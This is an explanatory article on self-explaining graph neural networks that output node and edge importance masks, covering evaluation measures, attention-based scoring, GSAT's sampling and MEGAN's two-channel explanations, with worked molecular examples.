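# Self-explaining graph neural networks that output node and edge importance masks

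## Graph networks, importance masks and built-in explanations

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Molecules fit this format well, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Social networks do too, and images and sentences can be converted to it. Most graph networks return only a prediction. A self-explaining one also returns an importance mask, a score between 0 and 1 for every node or every edge, and uses that mask to compute the prediction. High scores should mark the part of the graph that the prediction depends on. Scientists often want to know that part more than the prediction itself. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) point out in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* that knowing which chemical group gives a molecule some property can guide the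 next experiment.

### From a molecule to a prediction

2-Nitropropane, a solvent that causes mutations in bacteria, is a convenient small example. Without its hydrogens, it has six atoms and five bonds. The central carbon is bonded to two end carbons and a nitrogen, and the nitrogen is bonded to two oxygens, one by a double bond and one by a single bond in the usual drawing. The nitrogen and its oxygens form a nitro group, NO₂. In the network's input, each node v has a feature vector, here its element: (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for nitrogen and (0, 0, 1) for oxygen. Each edge can also have features b(v, w), such as the bond type.

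Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models for graphs were variants of one procedure, message passing. Every node v starts with its feature vector as its state h(v). One round of message passing then updates all the nodes at once:

m(v) = Σ MESSAGE(h(v), h(w), b(v, w)), summing over the neighbours w of v

h′(v) = UPDATE(h(v), m(v))

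MESSAGE and UPDATE are functions, usually small neural networks, whose weights are set by training. In a simple example, MESSAGE returns the neighbour's vector unchanged, and UPDATE adds the sum of the incoming messages to the node's own vector. The nitrogen has one carbon and two oxygens as neighbours, so its sum is (1, 0, 2) and its new state is (1, 1, 2). The central carbon's state becomes (3, 1, 0), each end carbon's (2, 0, 0) and each oxygen's (0, 1, 1). The end carbons' states don't yet depend on the nitrogen. They do after a second round, and after a third every state depends on all six atoms. After several rounds, a node's vector therefore describes a neighbourhood, which makes any score computed from it harder to interpret.

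After the last round, a readout combines the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, typically by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The result must not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed. Adding up the six vectors after one round gives (8, 4, 4). A final layer turns the graph vector into the output, which is a probability for each label in graph classification (say, "mutagenic" and "not mutagenic") and a number in graph regression. Gilmer and colleagues trained their networks on regression, predicting 13 quantum-mechanical properties for about 130,000 small organic molecules.

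### Masks, extractors and predictors

An edge mask for 2-nitropropane is a list of five scores, and a node mask is a list of six. Suppose a network gives the double N=O bond 0.9, the C–N bond 0.7, the single N–O bond 0.5 and each C–C bond 0.2. The two C–C bonds must get the same score because they occupy equivalent positions, which message passing cannot distinguish. These scores form a soft mask, which weights parts of the graph by fractions, whereas a hard mask would keep or drop each bond. One simple way to apply the scores is to multiply each message by the score of the edge it crosses. The carbon's message to the nitrogen then shrinks from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0, 0).

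Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write the general form of a self-explaining network as

f(G) = g(e(G))

where G is the input graph. The extractor e, normally a graph network itself, computes the scores and returns the masked graph. The predictor g turns the masked graph into a label or a number. Training usually fits the two together, and it uses only the correct labels. Nobody supplies the correct masks. The scores come out of whatever helps g to predict well, usually along with some added pressure on the mask to be selective.

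A post-hoc explainer takes a trained model that has already made its prediction from the whole graph and produces a mask for that prediction. GNNExplainer, for instance, searches for a subgraph that preserves the output, while gradient saliency scores each part of the graph by how strongly the output responds to it. Discarding the mask leaves the model and its prediction unchanged. In g(e(G)), the model uses the mask to compute its prediction, so different scores can produce a different answer. Some built-in explanations are not masks. *ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the input with a few learned prototypes, and *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2021) classifies a node by the labelled nodes most similar to it.

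### Why build the explanation in?

The best-known argument comes from outside graph learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observed that a separate explanation of a finished model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model redundant. An explanation can also closely match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produces them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately even though the model does not use race.

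Dai and Wang raised the same worry about graph networks, warning that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent a network because they do not come from it directly. Miao and colleagues made a more specific objection. Post-hoc explainers commonly judge a candidate subgraph by feeding it to the trained model, but that model learned from whole graphs, and subgraphs follow a different distribution. The model's output on a subgraph may therefore be a poor guide to how informative that subgraph is about the label. If e and g train together, g learns on masked graphs from the start.

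Rudin's argument applies only partly here. Rudin was defending models simple enough for a person to follow, such as a list of three rules. In g(e(G)), both e and g are opaque neural networks. Only the mask passed between them can be inspected, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the mask is informative.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that designers must prove inherent interpretability, which is "a claim until proven otherwise", and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. They give attention as a cautionary example. Many researchers had read its learned weights over the input as an explanation until experiments on language models cast doubt on that reading. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested one mask-based and two prototype-based graph networks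 and concluded that it is hard to call such networks faithful by design. Azzolin and colleagues proved that several mask-based networks can reach the best possible accuracy with masks unrelated to how they arrive at the label.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness underlies these disputes, and papers often blur it. Plausibility is how well a mask matches what people take to be the right explanation, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. Suppose most of the mutagens in a training set, but few of the other molecules, contain three carbons in a row, and a network comes to rely on that chain. For 2-nitropropane, a chemist would expect the mask to highlight the nitro group, but a faithful mask would highlight the three carbons.

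Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. They also insist that human annotations cannot measure faithfulness. An annotator knows from chemistry or language what a model should use, but cannot see what it did use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness in language models as an open problem, with a range of proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

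### Measuring a mask

Explanation AUC, the most common measure in this field, measures plausibility and requires a known correct explanation for each graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) follows the evaluation of GNNExplainer and treats the mask as a classifier of edges, where edges in the correct explanation are positives and all others are negatives. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half.

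For 2-nitropropane, let the right answer be the two bonds inside the nitro group.

| Bond | Inside the nitro group? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| N=O | yes | 0.9 |
| C–N | no | 0.7 |
| N–O | yes | 0.5 |
| C–C | no | 0.2 |
| C–C | no | 0.2 |

Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. The N=O bond scores higher than all three negatives, and the N–O bond scores higher than both C–C bonds but lower than the C–N bond. The positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, which many papers would report as 83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

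AUC depends only on the order of the scores, as Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) note in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, so dividing every score in the table by ten leaves it at 0.83. Researchers therefore also report sparsity, which is how little of the graph the mask retains. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, express the size of a soft mask as the sum of its scores divided by the number of edges, which is 2.5/5 = 0.5 in the example. For a hard mask, this is the share of edges it keeps. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a very large mask easily reproduces the original output but includes many uninformative edges, while a very small one may leave out something necessary for the prediction.

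Sufficiency and necessity are attempts to get at faithfulness, and they require no known right explanation. A highlighted part is sufficient if the prediction survives changes to everything else. It is necessary if changing the highlighted part changes the prediction. Christiansen and colleagues use a common pair of formulas for classification. Let y be the true label, ŷ the prediction from the whole graph, ŷ(E) the prediction from the highlighted part alone and ŷ(C) the prediction from the remainder alone. Writing 1[…] for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false,

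Fid⁻ = | 1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ(E) = y] |

Fid⁺ = | 1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ(C) = y] |

A low Fid⁻ indicates that the highlighted part of the graph is sufficient for the prediction, and a high Fid⁺ indicates that it is necessary. Suppose a network correctly labels 2-nitropropane a mutagen, and the mask highlights the C–N bond and both bonds to oxygen. If the network still outputs "mutagenic" when given only those three bonds, Fid⁻ is 0. If it outputs "not mutagenic" when they are removed and only the carbon skeleton remains, Fid⁺ is 1. Published Fid⁻ and Fid⁺ scores are averages over many graphs.

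These averages need careful interpretation because a network may keep its prediction on almost any fragment. Christiansen and colleagues therefore compare each value with the value for a random subgraph of the same size. The result also depends on how the measure alters the graph. Azzolin and colleagues list measures that delete the rest of the graph, remove edges at random, or swap in the remainder of another graph, and the same mask can pass one and fail another. A model may also behave differently on the fragments left by deletion than on whole graphs, an objection Miao and colleagues raised against post-hoc explainers.

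### Four shared test sets

Few real datasets come with known correct explanations, so researchers keep reusing the same handful of test sets. *TopInG* (2025) and *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) still use several of those described here.

Luo and colleagues built BA-2Motifs, a set of 1,000 synthetic graphs. Each consists of a Barabási–Albert graph, a random network in which new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones, with either a five-node house shape or a five-node cycle added. The added motif (a small recurring subgraph) determines the graph's label and serves as the correct explanation.

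MUTAG is a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Luo and colleagues used a version with 4,337 molecules and treated the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the correct explanation. They computed AUC only on the mutagens, since the other molecules have no agreed motif. Christiansen and colleagues used a dataset of 188 compounds, also called MUTAG, so results reported on MUTAG may not be comparable.

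For MNIST-75sp, Knyazev and colleagues converted images of handwritten digits into graphs of at most 75 superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), with edges that depend on the distance between patches. By convention, the correct explanation is every patch that contains some ink, although the blank space on the left of a 3 also helps distinguish it from an 8.

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spurious-Motif, a dataset of 18,000 synthetic graphs that each join a motif (cycle, house or crane) to a base (tree, ladder or wheel). The motif alone determines the label, but in the training data each motif appears with one particular base with probability b and with each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. At b = 0.9, the base predicts the training label nearly as well as the motif does. In the test data the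 pairing is random. A network that relies on the base, and whose mask faithfully highlights it, will get a poor explanation AUC on this dataset.

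## How a network scores its nodes and edges, and where the scores act

Two networks that fit the formula f(G) = g(e(G)) can still differ in what they compute their scores from, how much of the graph they keep and at which stage they apply the mask, and these differences change what a score of 0.9 means.

### Attention coefficients

Some graph networks weight their edges for reasons that have little to do with explanation. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced the plain sum over neighbours with a weighted average and let training determine the weights, which they called attention coefficients. For a node v and a neighbour w, their graph attention network (GAT) computes

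s(v, w) = LeakyReLU(a · [W h(v) ‖ W h(w)])

α(v, w) = exp(s(v, w)) / Σ exp(s(v, u)), summing over v's neighbours u and v itself

Here W is a learned matrix, a is a learned vector, and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The second line is a softmax, so the weights at each node are positive and sum to 1. The node's new state is Σ α(v, w) W h(w), passed through a nonlinear function. A GAT layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and joins or averages their results. Veličković and colleagues suggested in passing that the weights might help with interpretation, as attention weights had in machine translation.

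GAT weights are less specific than they look, as Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved. Split a into one half for the receiving node and one for the sender:

s(v, w) = LeakyReLU(a₁ · W h(v) + a₂ · W h(w))

For a given node v, the first term is the same for every neighbour. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the ranking of the neighbours depends only on a₂ · W h(w), which is computed from the sender w alone. If one head ranks a certain oxygen above a certain carbon, it does so for every atom bonded to both. The receiving node affects only how much the weights differ.

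Their fix, GATv2, moves a outside the LeakyReLU:

s(v, w) = a · LeakyReLU(W [h(v) ‖ h(w)])

GATv2 can rank neighbors differently for each node. Brody and colleagues tested this on a lookup task, in which the network has to match each query node to the key node with the same letter and output that key's number. A one-head GAT could not fit even the training graphs, while a one-head GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on test graphs with 100 keys.

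### Sigmoid scores

Self-explaining networks more often compute their scores with a small extra network. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, give a version for nodes and a version for edges, and note that edge scores are the more common:

p(v) = sigmoid(MLP(h(v)))

p(u, v) = sigmoid(MLP([h(u) ‖ h(v)]))

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small neural network that here returns a single number x. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps x to a value between 0 and 1. The vectors h come from the extractor's message passing, so a bond's score also reflects its surroundings. Joining two vectors end to end gives a different result depending on their order, so an undirected bond gets two scores, one for each direction, unless the designer averages them.

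The sigmoid scores each edge independently, whereas the softmax makes the weights at each node sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If a GAT layer gives every pair in 2-nitropropane the same s, the nitrogen averages four vectors, its three neighbours' and its own, each with a weight of 0.25. The double-bonded oxygen has only one neighbour, so the nitrogen's vector gets a weight of 0.5 there. The N=O bond thus has a weight of 0.25 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, only because the two atoms have different numbers of neighbours. Softmax weights therefore rank the inputs to one node but are a poor basis for ranking edges across a whole graph. The weights at a node also cannot all be low, so if none of its neighbours matters, the weight has to go to the node's own vector.

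Sigmoid scores can all be low or all be high. Tai and colleagues trained a sigmoid edge scorer on the prediction loss alone. (They list it as GAT, although it does not use softmax attention.) On BA-2Motifs, its explanation AUC was 0.99, so the motif's edges ranked near the top, but the average edge score was 0.70. On mutagenicity data, the AUC was 0.92 and the average score was 0.89. With an average that high, a threshold of 0.5 would mark more than three-quarters of the bonds as important.

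### Plain graph attention as an explanation

Many papers use the attention weights of a trained GAT as a baseline mask. A network with three layers and eight heads has 24 weights for each direction of each edge, so using them as a mask requires reducing them to one. Miao and colleagues see this as a basic difficulty, because it is far from obvious how to combine the weights with an irregular graph structure. Training also does little to make the weights a good mask, since a GAT learns whatever weights improve its predictions, and nothing in its loss rewards a low weight on an irrelevant edge.

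Attention weights are usually averaged over layers and heads to give importance scores, and the results are mediocre. *SES* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports explanation AUCs of 0.82, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.67 for attention weights on four synthetic node-classification datasets. GNNExplainer scored higher on all four, and gradient saliency on three.

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes poor attention-based explanations to averaging the weights across layers, rather than to attention itself. When a two-layer GAT labels a node, a second-layer weight on an edge two steps away has no effect on the label, because no layer remains to carry the message to that node. An average still includes that weight. The paper's method, GAtt, finds every place where an edge occurs on a message's path to the node, multiplies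 the edge's weight there by all the later weights on the path, and adds up the products.

In one example, the edge from node 40 to the target, node 27, has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The first-layer message must then cross node 27's link to itself, which also has a weight of 0.25, so GAtt gives the edge a score of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. A plain average of the edge's two weights would give 0.575.

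Combining attention weights with GAtt gives much more plausible explanations than averaging them. In three-layer GAT and GATv2 networks on two synthetic datasets, explanation AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.88 with averaging and between 0.86 and 1.00 with GAtt.

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues weakened one edge at a time in seven real datasets and correlated each edge's score with the resulting drop in the network's confidence. With GAT, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.88 for GAtt and 0.05 to 0.37 for the average. With GATv2, GAtt's correlation never exceeded 0.27.

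The GATv2 results don't support Shin and colleagues' general conclusion that attention-based graph networks are highly explainable. The test may be part of the problem. To weaken an edge, they set its s to 0 before the softmax, which lowers the edge's weight only if s was positive. GAT's LeakyReLU shrinks negative values towards 0, but in GATv2 s can be strongly negative, and setting it to 0 then strengthens the edge. For GAT, at least, the weights seem to explain a node's label fairly well once they are traced through the layers. Most of this evidence concerns labels for single nodes. When the network labels a whole graph, every node reaches the readout, so last-layer weights anywhere in the graph can matter.

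### Node scores, edge scores and conversion

A node mask on 2-nitropropane has one more entry than an edge mask, but it can represent less about structure. In a ring of three atoms, for example, an edge mask can drop one bond and keep the other two, while a node mask that keeps all three atoms also keeps all three bonds. However, an edge mask cannot score an atom with no bonds, and it is awkward for highlighting a single atom.

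Designers often need to convert between node and edge scores, because a dataset may mark nodes as the correct explanation while the network scores edges. *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) pools the scores of the edges around each node and multiplies the result by a separate node score. A simple way to convert node scores to edge scores is to give each edge the product of its two nodes' scores. Such conversions lose information. For example, averaging the bond scores around each atom in the earlier edge mask for 2-nitropropane gives the nitrogen (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3 = 0.7, the central carbon 0.37, the oxygens 0.9 and 0.5, and the end carbons 0.2. Multiplying these atom scores to recover the bond scores gives the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.26 instead of its original 0.7.

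| Bond | Original score | After conversion to nodes and back |
|---|---|---|
| N=O | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| C–N | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| N–O | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| C–C (each) | 0.2 | 0.07 |

The C–N and N–O bonds have swapped places in the ranking. Both bonds of the nitro group now rank above the rest, so the explanation AUC rises from 0.83 to 1 although the network has not changed. Comparisons between a node-scoring and an edge-scoring method can therefore depend on the conversion rule.

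### One encoder or two

The extractor computes scores from node vectors, and the predictor uses node vectors computed from the masked graph. The network that produces these vectors is called an encoder. The extractor and predictor can have separate encoders or share one. GSAT, by Miao and colleagues, uses a shared encoder. It first encodes the whole graph, and a small MLP turns the resulting vectors into edge scores. It then encodes the masked graph with the same weights, and a readout and a final layer produce the label.

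Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters and lets GSAT start from a pretrained graph network. Fine-tuning then adapts that network to masked graphs, so GSAT changes the model, unlike a post-hoc explainer. Miao and colleagues report that this fine-tuning almost never hurts prediction. But the same weights have to work on both whole and masked graphs, and an update that improves the predictions also shifts the scores. How much this affects the masks is unclear, because the ablation studies by Miao and colleagues vary the randomness and the training penalty but not the sharing.

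### Soft masks, top-k and random sampling

A soft mask is the easiest to train because a small change in any score produces a small change in the output. But it doesn't completely remove any node or edge. An edge with a score of 0.01 still carries a hundredth of its message, which a later layer with large weights can amplify.

Top-k selection keeps the k edges with the highest scores and drops the rest. With the 2-nitropropane scores, k = 2 keeps the N=O and C–N bonds. At k = 4, it keeps only one of the two C–C bonds, and the choice is arbitrary because their scores are equal. The right k also varies between molecules. Miao and colleagues give the example of solubility in water, where the groups that make a molecule less soluble range from a single chlorine atom to a C₁₀H₉ fragment. Top-k selection also makes training harder. Small changes in a score almost never change which edges survive,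 so the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each score, is zero nearly everywhere. Designers can keep the scores as weights on the surviving edges, which gives those scores a gradient, but the scores of dropped edges still get none.

GSAT takes a third route and treats each score p as a probability. In every training step it keeps an edge with probability p and drops it otherwise, which is a Bernoulli draw, or a weighted coin toss. An ordinary coin toss blocks the gradient just as top-k does. The Gumbel-softmax trick gets around this by moving the randomness into a separate number. For an edge with p = 0.9, it works as follows:

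1. Convert the score to its logit, ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)), which is log 9, or about 2.20.
2. Draw a number u at random between 0 and 1 and compute the noise n = log u − log(1 − u). If u is 0.3, n is about −0.85.
3. Add the two, which gives 1.35. A hard draw would keep the edge if this sum is positive. That happens exactly when u is greater than 1 − p, and so with probability p.
4. Instead of the hard decision, compute sigmoid((ℓ + n)/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. At τ = 1 the edge gets a weight of 0.79. At τ = 0.1 it gets more than 0.999.

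With a low draw of u = 0.05, the sum is −0.75, and the same edge gets 0.32 at τ = 1 and less than 0.001 at τ = 0.1. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore close to a real coin toss. The noise does not depend on p, so the gradient can pass through the sigmoid to ℓ and from there to the extractor. A very low temperature brings back the original problem, because the sigmoid is then almost flat for most draws and passes little gradient.

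The formula printed by Tai and colleagues adds the noise to the score itself, which is probably a notation error. If the formula were implemented as printed, an edge with a score of 0.9 would survive only 71% of hard draws, and an edge with a score of 0 would survive half of them.

Networks that sample masks during training usually drop the randomness at prediction time and use the scores p directly as a soft mask. The predictor then receives fractions, although it was trained on nearly hard masks. Tai and colleagues point out this mismatch, and some designs reduce it by averaging predictions over many sampled subgraphs. The randomness still seems to help, since GSAT's explanation AUC fell without it in Miao and colleagues' tests on Spurious-Motif.

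### Where the mask acts

A predictor can apply the mask to the input features, to the messages, or to the node vectors at the readout. A graph of two connected nodes, A and B, is enough to show the difference. A has the feature 1 and B has the feature 5. In one round of message passing, each node adds its neighbour's number to its own, and the readout then adds up the two results. Suppose the mask is meant to keep A and discard B.

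| Mask | A after one round | B after one round | Sum at the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Readout mask that keeps only A | 6 | 6, then dropped | 6 |
| Edge mask of 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Input mask that sets B's feature to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge mask of 0 and readout mask that keeps only A | 1 | 5, then dropped | 1 |

The readout mask acts after B's 5 has already been added to A's value, making it 6, so a prediction that appears to rest on A alone still depends on B. An edge mask of 0 blocks the 5 from reaching A, but B still enters the readout directly, and the sum is again 6. Leaving only A's own feature requires both masks. The input mask also removes B's 5, but B remains a node, so it receives A's value and adds it to the sum a second time. Setting a feature to 0 can also be ambiguous because, as Teufel and colleagues note, 0 may be an ordinary value in the data.

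More rounds of message passing make a readout mask less informative. After three rounds on 2-nitropropane, for example, a mask that keeps only the nitrogen can pass on information about the whole molecule. With an edge mask, the scores along a message's path multiply. A message from the single-bonded oxygen to the central carbon crosses bonds with scores of 0.5 and 0.7, so it arrives at 0.35 of its original strength.

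GSAT multiplies the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes share an edge) by its edge scores, so the scores affect the messages in every round of message passing. MEGAN applies its node mask only at the readout, after message passing ends.

This argument about the design shows that a readout mask can let hidden information through, but not how much a trained network relies on that information. To measure that reliance, one could train the same network with the mask at each position, then alter the features of low-scoring nodes and record how much the output changes. MEGAN's own faithfulness measure switches off part of the mask at the readout and checks whether the prediction moves in the expected direction. This shows that the mask affects the output, but not whether the information in a highlighted atom's vector came from that atom or from its neighbours.

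An edge mask can also fail to show a node's influence, because the extractor scores the edges after message passing over the whole graph. Node B's feature can therefore affect the scores of the remaining edges even when the predictor never receives a message from B.

### Separate masks for features

Node and edge scores identify important nodes and edges, but not which features of a node matter. SES, the network of Huang and colleagues, adds a feature mask that scores every feature of every node. An MLP computes this mask from the node vectors after the first layer, and a sigmoid scorer computes a second mask for the edges. SES multiplies the input features by the first mask and the adjacency matrix by the second, so both act before any message passing in the predictor.

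SES classifies nodes, such as papers in Cora, a citation network where each feature records a word. To test the feature mask, Huang and colleagues deleted each paper's five highest-scoring words. With a standard graph convolutional network as the encoder, accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for words selected using GNNExplainer. SES trains partly on its own masked inputs, and without that part of the loss the drop was only 5.3 points. Training on masked inputs thus made the masks much more faithful by this measure. On CiteSeer, another citation network, accuracy fell by 16.1 points with SES, 4.3 with GNNExplainer and 1.8 with SES trained without the masked-input loss.

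Scoring every feature of every node makes the explanation much larger. Cora has 2,708 papers and 1,433 word features, so its feature mask has almost 3.9 million entries, although only the entries for words that occur in a paper affect the result.

### The choices and their costs

| Choice | Option | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Softmax attention | Weights depend on the number of neighbours, and each edge has one per layer and head |
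| | Sigmoid on node vectors | All scores can stay high unless training penalises them |
| What gets a score | Nodes | Cannot drop one bond and keep both of its atoms |
| | Edges | Cannot score an isolated node |
| | Features as well | Many more scores to read |
| Encoder | Shared | The same weights must suit whole and masked graphs |
| | Separate | More parameters to train |
| Selection | Soft mask | Weak signals still get through |
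| | Top-k | One fixed size for all graphs, and no training signal for dropped edges |
| | Random sampling | Noisy training, and a mismatch if prediction uses soft scores |
| Where the mask acts | Input features | Zero may be a meaningful value, and the node itself remains |
| | Messages | A node's own vector still reaches the readout |
| | Readout | Vectors of retained nodes already contain their neighbours' information |

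## MEGAN: separate masks for evidence that raises and lowers a prediction

In regression, a single importance mask doesn't show whether a part of the input raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose a network predicts how well a molecule dissolves in water. Carbon rings and long carbon chains lower solubility, while groups containing oxygen or nitrogen usually raise it. If a molecule has both a ring and a hydroxyl group (OH), a good mask gives both high scores, so a chemist can see that both matter but not that they have opposite effects.

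Some post-hoc explainers, such as Grad-CAM, can return negative as well as positive values. Teufel and colleagues point out that masks derived from attention usually can't, because their scores run from 0 to 1. Their network, MEGAN (multi-explanation graph attention network), therefore produces several masks, called channels, for the same prediction, each with an assigned meaning. For regression there are two, one for evidence that lowers the prediction and one for evidence that raises it. The number of channels, K, is a design choice and does not depend on how many numbers the network predicts.

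### From attention heads to channels

MEGAN consists of L layers of GATv2 attention, and each layer has one head per channel. MEGAN passes messages with the usual softmax weights, but it builds its explanation from the attention logits, which are the raw edge scores before the softmax. Write A(l, e, k) for the logit that head k in layer l gives edge e, and h(v) for the vector of node v after the last layer. The masks and the prediction then follow in five steps:

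1. Edge mask: E(e, k) = sigmoid(A(1, e, k) + … + A(L, e, k))
2. Pooled edge score: P(v, k) = the mean of E(e, k) over the edges at node v
3. Node mask: V(v, k) = P(v, k) · S(v, k), where S(v, k) is a second score that a small network computes from h(v)
4. Readout: g(k) = Σ V(v, k) h(v), summing over all nodes v
5. Prediction: ŷ = MLP([g(1) ‖ … ‖ g(K)])

All K readouts use the same node vectors and differ only in their weights. A node scores high in a channel only if its edges and its own vector both give high values for that channel.

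Applying a sigmoid to the logits avoids the softmax's dependence on the number of neighbours, but it also makes the edge mask correspond less closely to the messages. If every logit at a node rises from 0 to 3, the softmax weights stay the same, while the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The edge mask affects the prediction only through the node mask at the readout, and does not scale the messages.

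### A four-atom molecule with two channels

Without its hydrogens, 1-propanol is a chain of three carbons (C1, C2 and C3) followed by an oxygen (O), with three bonds between them. In this example, channel 1 holds evidence for lower solubility and channel 2 evidence for higher solubility. The numbers below are invented, and both directions of a bond get the same logit to keep the example short. In a two-layer network, the logits might add up as follows.

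| Bond | Channel 1 logits | Channel 1 score | Channel 2 logits | Channel 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1–C2 | 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 | 0.9 | −1.0 − 1.2 = −2.2 | 0.1 |
| C2–C3 | 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 | 0.7 | −0.35 − 0.5 = −0.85 | 0.3 |
| C3–O | −1.4 − 0.8 = −2.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2 | 0.9 |

C2 has two bonds, so its pooled score in channel 1 is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. Multiplying each pooled score by the atom's own score gives the node masks.

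| Atom | Channel 1: pooled × own = mask | Channel 2: pooled × own = mask | Node vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | (2, 0) |
| C2 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | (3, 0) |
| C3 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | (2, 1) |
| O | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | (1, 1) |

C3 gets a moderate score in both channels, which the design allows. The readouts are the weighted sums of the node vectors:

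g(1) = 0.81(2, 0) + 0.72(3, 0) + 0.20(2, 1) + 0.02(1, 1) = (4.20, 0.22)

g(2) = 0.02(2, 0) + 0.02(3, 0) + 0.30(2, 1) + 0.81(1, 1) = (1.51, 1.11)

Joining the two channels' vectors gives (4.20, 0.22, 1.51, 1.11). Suppose the output network is a single layer with weights −0.5, 0, 0 and 5. Channel 1 then contributes −2.10 and channel 2 contributes 5.55. For regression, the version of MEGAN in kgcnn, the graph network library that Teufel and colleagues built on, adds these contributions to a fixed reference value r. If r = −3 on the logarithmic scale commonly used for solubility, the prediction is −3 − 2.10 + 5.55 = 0.45.

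### Co-training the channels

These five steps don't force channel 1 to be the one that lowers the prediction. The network could highlight the oxygen in channel 1 and the carbons in channel 2 instead, and with the output weights swapped to match, it would still predict 0.45. When Teufel and colleagues trained networks on the predictions alone, the networks found the right motifs but often put them in the wrong channels.

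MEGAN addresses this with co-training, an extra loss that depends only on the masks. The loss adds up the node scores in each channel, s(k) = Σ V(v, k), and requires the sum to approximate the answer by itself. It compares a graph's true value y with a reference value r, usually the mean of the training values. The distance between y and r should match s(1) when y is below r and s(2) when y is above r.

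The formula printed in the 2022 workshop paper, and again in the 2023 conference version, has a sign problem. It penalises the squared difference between s(k) and r + y. If propanol's true value is 0.6, that sets a target of −3 + 0.6 = −2.4, which a sum of scores between 0 and 1 can never reach. The code in kgcnn uses the absolute distance instead:

t = M · |y − r| / (R/2)

L_exp = |s(1) − t| if y < r, and |s(2) − t| if y > r

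R is the width of the expected range of values, and the multiplier M converts a distance in solubility into an amount of highlighting. With R = 18 and M = 5, propanol's target is t = 5 × 3.6/9 = 2.0. Its channel 2 scores add up to 1.15, so the loss is 0.85 and training pushes the scores up. Channel 1 gets no co-training signal from this molecule because y is above r.

The full training loss combines three terms:

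L = L_pred + γ L_exp + β L_sparsity

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, and γ and β set the weights of the other two terms. The sparsity term penalises the sum of all the node scores, which is 1.75 + 1.15 = 2.90 for propanol. In the regression code, channel 2 never has a target of zero for an insoluble molecule, so only the sparsity term directly discourages high channel 2 scores for those molecules. The current version of the software also has an offset setting, and increasing it makes the masks sparser.

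The meaning of a mask also depends on the reference value r. "Raises the prediction" means "pushes it above r", and the kgcnn documentation warns that a different reference gives different explanations.

Co-training makes the intended assignment likely but doesn't guarantee it. Teufel and colleagues report two rare failures that occurred even with reasonable values of γ. In explanation leakage, evidence from one channel shows up faintly in the other. In explanation flipping, an unlucky starting point causes the two channels to swap roles.

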